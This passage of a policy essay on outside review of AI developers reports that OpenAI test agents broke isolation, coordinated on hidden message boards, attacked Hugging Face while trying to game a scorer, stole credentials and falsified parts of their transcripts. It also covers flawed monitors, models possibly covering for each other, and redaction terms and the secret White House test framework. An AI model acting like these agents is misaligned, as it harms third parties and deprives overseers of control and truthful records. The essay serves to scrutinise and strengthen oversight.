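The materiality test in Anthropic's policy has a similar gap, because it covers only cuts that are material to the reviewer's *disagreements* with the report. A reviewer may also agree with a claim because of a passage that the public can't see. The material cuts in the pilot report were an example, since METR used the hidden details to justify agreeing that the conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. METR reported these cuts because it considered whether they mattered to its assessment as a whole, but a reviewer who followed the policy's wording strictly could have answered that nothing was material.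 Anthropic could close this gap by asking which of the reviewer's conclusions, favourable or not, depend on something it removed.

Employees who have seen the full text could also dispute a false statement from METR without revealing the hidden passage. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But employees can check only what Anthropic wrote down, and those who saw the full report might not have known that a colleague had left a survey question unanswered.

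## Outside reviewers inside AI companies after the Hugging Face breach

METR's reviews of risk reports dealt with possible future harm. In the summer of 2026, METR took on an investigation of containment that had already failed.

That July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for ways to cheat the scoring. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half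 days. The agents compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Seven questions about the agents

OpenAI asked for an outside assessment, and the two sides agreed on its terms on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. Their 91-page report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out to answer seven questions:

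1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal it?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour? (OpenAI requested this one.)

None of the seven covers how well the containment worked. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI also limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigators had no mandate to examine either.

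The public has only OpenAI's account of those subjects. The investigators did not see it before publication or try to confirm it. Someone who hears that outside researchers investigated the breach could easily assume that the researchers examined the measure that failed. The Clipper panel left a similar impression in 1993, when it approved the cipher before it finished assessing the rest of the system.

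METR had published its own ideas about what such an investigation should cover the day before it reached the agreement. The agreement's terms left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The first question became more pressing in November, when California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

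OpenAI may have had practical reasons for the limits. Its staff were still investigating, and three outsiders could not have covered everything in the two days it first offered them.

### Late transcripts and AI readers

The investigators first visited OpenAI from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. They had a copy of the agents' message board and about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they probably include too many agents that joined the attack and too few that refused or only talked about it. This makes them a poor basis for estimating how common any behaviour was.

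OpenAI invited the investigators back on August 5 and 6 to clear up questions about the data. After the investigators noted in their second draft that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again on August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some of these were also in the earlier set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts. So for most of their time on site, the investigators had less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually used, and they got the rest ten days before publication.

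They also checked whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. A missing agent would mean that some of the relevant activity was missing too. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 is fairly small (an estimate of 90%, for example, could easily be off by six percentage points either way), but checking one is much better than taking the company's word for it.

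The investigation had other gaps. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't rule out falsifications they had missed. By July 19 some agents had administrator rights over the system that held the message board. OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20, so agents could have altered it first, though the investigators thought this unlikely. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

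The investigators also could not run the main model involved, an unreleased one that accounted for 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that the investigators could study only what the model had already done. They could not test whether it would behave better with different instructions or with the impossible tasks fixed.

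The amount of text was an even bigger obstacle. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. All 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or about 31 years of full-time work. The three investigators had at most 18 person-days on site.

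They therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered until the company provided a version without them. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI readers had much worse judgement than human researchers and that their work was hard to check. Greenblatt later wrote that their output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to the magazine Mother Jones. In one case, an AI reader summarised an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive.

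Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, producing the other 122 transcripts in the larger set. The investigators had no specific evidence that their AI readers deliberately played anything down. However, if a future investigation concerned models that were covering for one another, this method could fail without anyone noticing. Using another company's model as a second reader would reduce the risk, although OpenAI would have to let a competitor's product process its transcripts.

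### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property. Some of the others appear as paraphrases, marked with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, including details about the length of the transcripts.

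A competitor might learn something about OpenAI's training methods from enough of its models' raw reasoning, so a limit is defensible, even if thirty is arbitrary. The marked paraphrases are a good compromise, because readers can see which words come from the agents and which from the investigators. As in METR's four-company report, a statement at the top said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

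It is harder to tell how much the authors held back. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They say in a footnote that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They say they still stand by their substantive claims. The report's facts are probably more reliable than its emphasis, because if the authors toned anything down, it was more likely a criticism of OpenAI than a count of messages.

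Some readers objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI set the dates, had to approve the questions, supplied the data and computing, and could redact the result. It could also decline to invite anyone next time. By the definition used for the other cases, the investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI did not employ or pay the investigators, who reached their own conclusions, but it directed what they investigated.

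One reply is that nobody has shown any of the findings to be wrong, and that without the investigation the public would have had only OpenAI's account. The outside reviewers also added to what was known about the agents' goal. The Decoder had reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. This matters for preventing another breach, because guarding the answers more closely might not have removed the reason for this one.

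The reply works well for the questions the investigators answered, but it doesn't help with the ones OpenAI kept out of scope, for which the public still has only the company's account.

### What outsiders could have discovered

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, Thorsten Holz discusses recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz gives the companies credit for reporting this, but he points out that people outside them had no way to "discover, reproduce, or verify" what had happened.

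He is a little too pessimistic about discovery, because a victim can detect an attack without help from the attacker's developer. Hugging Face noticed the attack, called the FBI and published its own forensic analysis. But it could not have used its own records to discover most of what happened inside OpenAI, such as the months of unauthorised message boards. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, there might have been no outside victim to raise the alarm.

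Holz is right about reproduction, since even OpenAI's researchers no longer had access to the main model. OpenAI also controlled how much anyone could verify. The METR and Redwood investigators verified a good deal about a single week, but they needed the company's cooperation at every stage.

### The September promises

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company before its release. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings,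 which evaluators cannot learn from the model alone. Finally, models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

The heads of both leading companies had promised something similar a few weeks earlier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

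Evaluators responded with a public letter setting out their minimum conditions. They wanted independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. At the end of the month the companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which called for independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

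A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can choose another evaluator next time. METR had already admitted to this pressure, and the letter's demand for protection from retaliation addresses it.

### Who controls publication

Before these promises, evaluators had worked under contracts that gave them little freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces extracts from several. Evaluators needed written approval before publishing their work. The outputs of unreleased models were confidential, and under one extract so were the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator might not have been able to disclose how it was constrained. Under another extract, the duty of confidentiality lapsed after two years, except for trade secrets.

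OpenAI defended these rules by saying that evaluators needed sensitive information to do their work, and that it reviewed their publications to protect this information and catch factual errors. It listed several evaluators, including METR, that had published after such a review, and said it never made payment depend on the results. Checking for errors is useful, but a company can do that by sending comments. It needs a veto only to protect confidential information, and only over the passages that contain it.

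The negotiations that followed the September promises began with terms close to those in the old contracts. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. By October 8 the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed.

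Neither company fully accepted this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

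Anthropic's distinction may make sense for protecting secrets, since a new evaluator might not know which details are sensitive. It makes less sense for public trust, because readers know least about a new evaluator and would be reading a report that the company had approved.

This could affect Faculty, the Accenture-owned AI business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported on the talks in October, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, Faculty's first reports will need Anthropic's approval. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

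### The summer pilot

On October 22 METR and Redwood disclosed that they had already piloted an embedded evaluation at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that it ran from July 21 to August 11, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. Each group sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI's computers, which never left the building.

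METR and Redwood found flaws. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI had a good reason to keep details of the flaws private, at least until it had fixed them. Stopping the reviewers from saying that OpenAI had removed something is much harder to justify. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing that a passage was missing, but readers who can't find out whether anything is missing have to treat the whole summary more cautiously.

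These terms were also stricter than the standard practice OpenAI had described to Reuters earlier that month. OpenAI had presumably agreed on the terms with METR and Redwood in July, before the September promises. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

The pilot is still a useful precedent. A reviewer who reads a monitor's code can find weaknesses that an outsider sending test requests might never find, and OpenAI had a chance to repair them before anyone published them. A short second visit to test the repairs would have made the review much more useful.

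### The November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three evaluate AI models, and Goodfire makes tools for studying what happens inside them.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, including versions saved during training; relevant training data; monitoring records; approved staff | OpenAI may withhold material on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
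| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and their transcripts | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
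| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, which the announcements describe only as "deep access" | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's role seems closer to technical help than to outside review. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its first task is to help OpenAI improve its models. The AI newsletter thezvi, which compared the four agreements, says this arrangement is much like contract work.

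Apollo Research has the longest of the announced stays. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't occurred in OpenAI's internal use of the models, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Because the claims are specific, readers will know afterwards which ones passed. This approach also leaves the company some control, because the claims have to be agreed on.

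Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions under which an assessor will work. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will work on site for six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and it will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

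That committee could be an important safeguard because it can compare the full text with the published version. But it belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, so people who distrust OpenAI may not find it reassuring.

The rule about internal models is more troubling. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released, but its public results will cover only released models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had never been released. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on an internal one, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public.

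### Redaction and attestation

OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's and Transluce's reports, but both reviewers can tell readers how much the redactions matter. This is a clear improvement on the earlier terms.

| Agreement with OpenAI | What OpenAI controls | What the reviewer may say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Contract extracts published in 2025 | Written approval before publication | Under one extract, the terms themselves are confidential |
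| Summer 2026 pilot | Only a summary is public, and OpenAI may redact it | It may not independently disclose redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI may redact non-public information | The scope and terms, and whether anything important is missing |
| Apollo, November 2026 | OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which attestations OpenAI refused |
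| Transluce, November 2026 | OpenAI may redact non-public information, and internal-only models are off limits | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This rule will be hard to enforce in public, because unfavourable findings often rest on confidential evidence, and OpenAI can then truthfully cite confidentiality as its reason for removing them. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction is probably more useful. If Apollo wrote that a redaction had removed its main evidence for a criticism, readers would still know that the criticism existed.

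Apollo's agreement also has a rule for things its staff hear in conversation. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells an assessor that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for an attestation, and can publish if OpenAI signs one. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi.

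The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, and it gives the company a reason to answer, because a string of refusals would look bad. But when OpenAI refuses, readers might learn only that it declined to confirm something about monitoring, and they could not tell a dangerous lapse from a trivial one. Apollo would help them most by saying how serious the unconfirmed claim would be if it were true.

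### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

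Von Arx objects that employees "help you find your blind spots". Assessors can request a document only if they have some idea that it exists. GAO's staff had the same trouble at Texas A&M, where the officials who knew about the infection kept quiet, and assessors who see only selected files and meet only selected staff are in roughly the same position as GAO's staff were.

The rule on conversations may also discourage employees who want to report a problem, since OpenAI will learn that they have been in touch. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. All three researchers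 criticised the November terms. One, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given Altman's promise.

thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This may be the most important gap. Finding out whether a company follows its own rules seldom requires access to secret algorithms. It requires records of decisions and conversations with the people who made them, which are among the things that the agreements restrict most.

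Defending OpenAI's approach, spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It plans a second, broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027 and has provisionally agreed with METR on another study of its monitors.

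Companies also have reasons not to let outsiders read everything. Their internal messages contain personal matters and customer information, and an outsider with unrestricted access could take valuable research to a rival. Those are good reasons to restrict some channels, require training and make assessors wait before they work for a competitor, but they don't explain why the company needs to know which employees have spoken to an assessor.

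The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, but the assessments still have some value, and several critics welcomed them as a first step. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Hardly any voluntary review would meet that standard, because a company that chooses to let reviewers in can always set conditions.

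Better access wouldn't be enough either, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's study of the company's research speed show. An evaluator needs the right to publish as well as the right to look, and a company can grant one while restricting the other.

### How the terms compare with proposed standards

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, launched an auditing institute called AVERI. Its founding paper, which has 47 co-authors according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), proposed the AI Assurance Levels. These range from audits of a system over a limited period (AAL-1) to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor (AAL-4).

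The November assessments seem to belong near the bottom of that scale because they are temporary, cover agreed subjects, and rely on material and staff the company selected. Assessors can catch honest mistakes under these conditions and could well notice a careless lie, but a company determined to hide something could leave it out of the agreed scope. AAL-4 isn't yet feasible, so it would be unfair to fault OpenAI for not reaching it. A fairer criticism is that some of the restrictions, such as the one on contact with employees, make deception easier than it needs to be.

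The results are more mixed when measured against the three access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues. The basic level calls for at least 20 business days, but the summer pilot lasted 16 weekdays and the Hugging Face investigators had six days, including a weekend. Transluce's six weeks meet the minimum, even allowing for the Christmas holidays, and Apollo's four months far exceed it. Apollo will also see training data, some of which the proposal reserves for its top level. But the published terms don't mention some middle-level tools, such as retraining a model to bring out suppressed abilities.

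In October, METR wrote that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI admitted in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Within the chosen training run, however, METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more, which the fixed list of seven questions in August did not allow.

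None of these standards covers the evaluator's own secrets in much detail. An assessor who runs private tests on OpenAI's computers may reveal their contents to the company. MINT Research describes an arrangement that avoids this. Three Google DeepMind researchers write that under it "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An embedded assessor could keep part of the test set outside the company and run it later on the released model, through an ordinary customer account. If the model did much worse on those questions than on the ones OpenAI might have seen, the assessor would have good reason to suspect that the model had learned the test.

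## The unpublished White House framework for testing AI models

An outside evaluator has good reason to hide its test questions from the company it is testing. The US government hides its AI test questions too, along with nearly everything else about how it reviews the most capable models, including exactly which models qualify for review and what happens to one that does badly. Here the reviewer is keeping its own method secret, whereas in the earlier cases outsiders were trying to check an owner's secret design.

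### What the June order classifies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register published its text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies, including the NSA, 60 days to set up a test and a framework for using it.

The agencies had to create a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how capable AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models reach it.

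The order doesn't describe the framework as classified. It calls it "voluntary" and lists three things that a developer should be able to do:

- ask the government whether a model is covered
- give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

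Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often place them before the public release. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest review the order mentions is about as long as the shortest that Charnock and colleagues proposed for basic outside access.

The order sets no pass mark and no penalty for a bad result. It also rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that developers may have to ask the government whether their models are covered, because the benchmark is classified.

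Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave developers a reason to doubt that the review was voluntary. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Five senators described the episode in an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), writing that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak finding, and had lifted the controls after 18 days. After that, a developer might well submit its next model without being told to.

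### Finished in August and shown to a few companies

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites an Axios report that quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

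Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected these details:

- A covered model is closed (the developer doesn't release it for download), state of the art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk".
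- Developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, not early versions.
- Officials from several parts of the administration do the review, not one agency.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the developer's own staff can use it only to a limited extent.

The limit on staff access would itself be a containment measure. It might restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, like the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, at least for 30 days. But Apollo's objection to testing models shortly before release also applies to this limit, since problems may start much earlier.

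Nobody has to publish the results of a review or disclose which companies took part, according to CBS News. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, its newest model at the time, but the public doesn't know how long officials had access to it, what they tried or what they found.

The government may have been more open before. In a June letter on the U.S. Senate website (2026), Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that officials had told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its findings on the most capable models.

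### The public-records case

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy (2026) also asked the agencies to justify anything they withheld and, if they couldn't separate the secret parts of a document from the rest, to describe how much of it was secret. It sued on September 1.

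One of the four, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the office had blacked out nearly everything. He could learn little except that its director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

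Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the legal authority for it, the names of the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four agencies. They had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. The list of withheld records, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), is more informative than the 132 pages:

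| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, privileged internal communications |
| Draft of an executive order, May 24, which the government cites as its record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential commercial information |

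The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified, so the agencies' use of it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been wrong. The seven pages may also include the classified threshold, but then the agencies could have blacked it out and released the rest. They say they couldn't reasonably separate any part.

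Part of the claim about internal communications also looks doubtful. The privilege for those communications partly protects advice that officials give before a decision, but by August the decision seemed final and several companies had seen the result. The government didn't cite national security as a reason to withhold its record on legal authority. It may be entitled to keep its lawyers' advice private, but disclosing which law it relies on wouldn't help an attacker.

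The messages about trusted partners start on June 25, about five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving early access before they had finished the rules for it.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6. The framework still seems to be unpublished as of early December. The White House announced a meeting on December 3 with companies that had signed its separate accord on AI safety. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The report doesn't mention publishing the framework.

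### The case for secret tests

The White House has argued that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This argument is strong for the test items. To find out whether a model can break into a power company's control system, a tester needs a realistic system with a realistic flaw. If the NSA knows of a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't, a test built on it is practically a set of instructions for an attack. Even a test built from well-known flaws would show which attacks the government expects and, by omission, which it has overlooked.

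Secrecy also keeps the test accurate. A company that wanted to avoid the review would want its model to score low. If it knew the questions, it could train the model to do badly on those tasks while keeping the underlying skill. If the answers were online, even an honest company's model might learn them and look more dangerous than it was.

Publishing test results can also help attackers, because a capable model may find real flaws in widely used software that nobody has fixed yet. A columnist at Semafor argues that the review's real use is to give the government early notice of what is coming. He writes that this could be valuable for cyber attack and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway.

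The White House showed the framework to AI companies and hid it from everyone else. The danger of companies training their models to the test doesn't explain this, because that is a reason to hide the questions from the companies.

### The case against a secret framework

According to the Cato Institute, the purpose of testing is for someone other than the developer to tell the public whether the developer's safety claims are sound. A secret review can't do this, because the public doesn't know who the evaluators are, what they assumed or whether they are competent. Cato also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model.

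The Semafor columnist would probably answer that the government isn't certifying anything. He thinks nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there is little to hide. The order partly supports him, since it covers only cyber capabilities and doesn't define what counts as passing. But if he is right, the public needs to know, or people may take a company's statement that it submitted its model as a sign that the model is safe.

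Critics also worry about favouritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has a history of rewarding and punishing companies, and has already retaliated against AI developers. In February it ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. If officials now judged an Anthropic model too dangerous to release, outsiders couldn't tell whether the decision was based on the model's risks or on that dispute. There is no public evidence that favouritism has affected a review, but the secret rules would probably keep any such evidence hidden. They would also make it hard for honest officials to show that they had acted fairly.

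In September, 28 organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), warns that a framework known only to the largest companies may entrench them. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies that weren't briefed have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. The overall effect on competition is less clear. Nolan reports that excluding downloadable models could spare smaller developers some obstacles or push customers towards rivals with government approval.

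The five senators fear that unpredictable rules will drive customers to Chinese models. They mention that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic's suspension. The increase may show the effect of a sudden shutdown, but it is weak evidence about the effect of an unpublished framework.

Keeping the framework unpublished also hinders safety research. Protect Democracy points out that researchers working to prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face can't find out whether the government tests for it. They may duplicate its work, or leave a gap because they assume the government has covered it.

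### What the government could publish

The dispute looks much smaller when the framework is split into parts:

| Part | Would publishing it help an attacker? |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of model are covered | Hardly |
| Which agencies do the testing | Hardly |
| What follows from a bad result, and how to appeal | No |
| Whether a released model went through the review | Hardly |
| The exact threshold | Somewhat, since a developer could aim just below it |
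| The names of the trusted partners | Somewhat, since a thief would know where to look for an unreleased model |
| The test items | Yes |
| Flaws that the tests uncovered | Yes, until someone repairs them |

The critics and defenders barely disagree about keeping the test items and unrepaired flaws secret. Protect Democracy told the court that it isn't seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The 28 organisations accept that the government may have to withhold some parts, and the senators offered to take the sensitive part of their answer in a classified annex. Cato would also keep details secret if they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The defenders' arguments for secrecy are mostly about what the tests contain, and the Semafor columnist concedes that hiding the whole process doesn't inspire confidence. Nobody seems to have explained publicly why an attacker would benefit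 from knowing which agencies do the testing or what happens after a bad result.

The disagreement about trusted partners is more substantial. Protect Democracy wants their names, but the government says it derived them from confidential customer lists that companies gave it. The risk of theft is another reason for caution. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would avoid most of these problems and still help people judge whether the choices were fair. Similarly, the government could say in a sentence what a covered model can do and keep the exact threshold score secret.

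Even if everyone agrees to keep the test items secret, someone outside the government should check their quality. The senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. The government allowed something similar in 1993, when five outsiders with security clearances examined Skipjack and reported publicly. A similar panel could judge whether the tests are realistic and whether every company faces the same ones. If the NSA published a fingerprint of each version of the test, the panel could confirm years later that nobody had swapped in a harder one for a company out of favour. The agency could also release old items once manufacturers had fixed the flaws involved and testers had stopped using the items.

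## What AI laws allow developers to withhold

The White House framework is voluntary, but several state laws bind AI developers. California, New York and Illinois require the largest companies to publish documents on how they manage catastrophic risks, but let them redact passages first. The three laws have almost the same rule on redactions and differ more in who outside the company, if anyone, sees the full text.

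### California's SB 53

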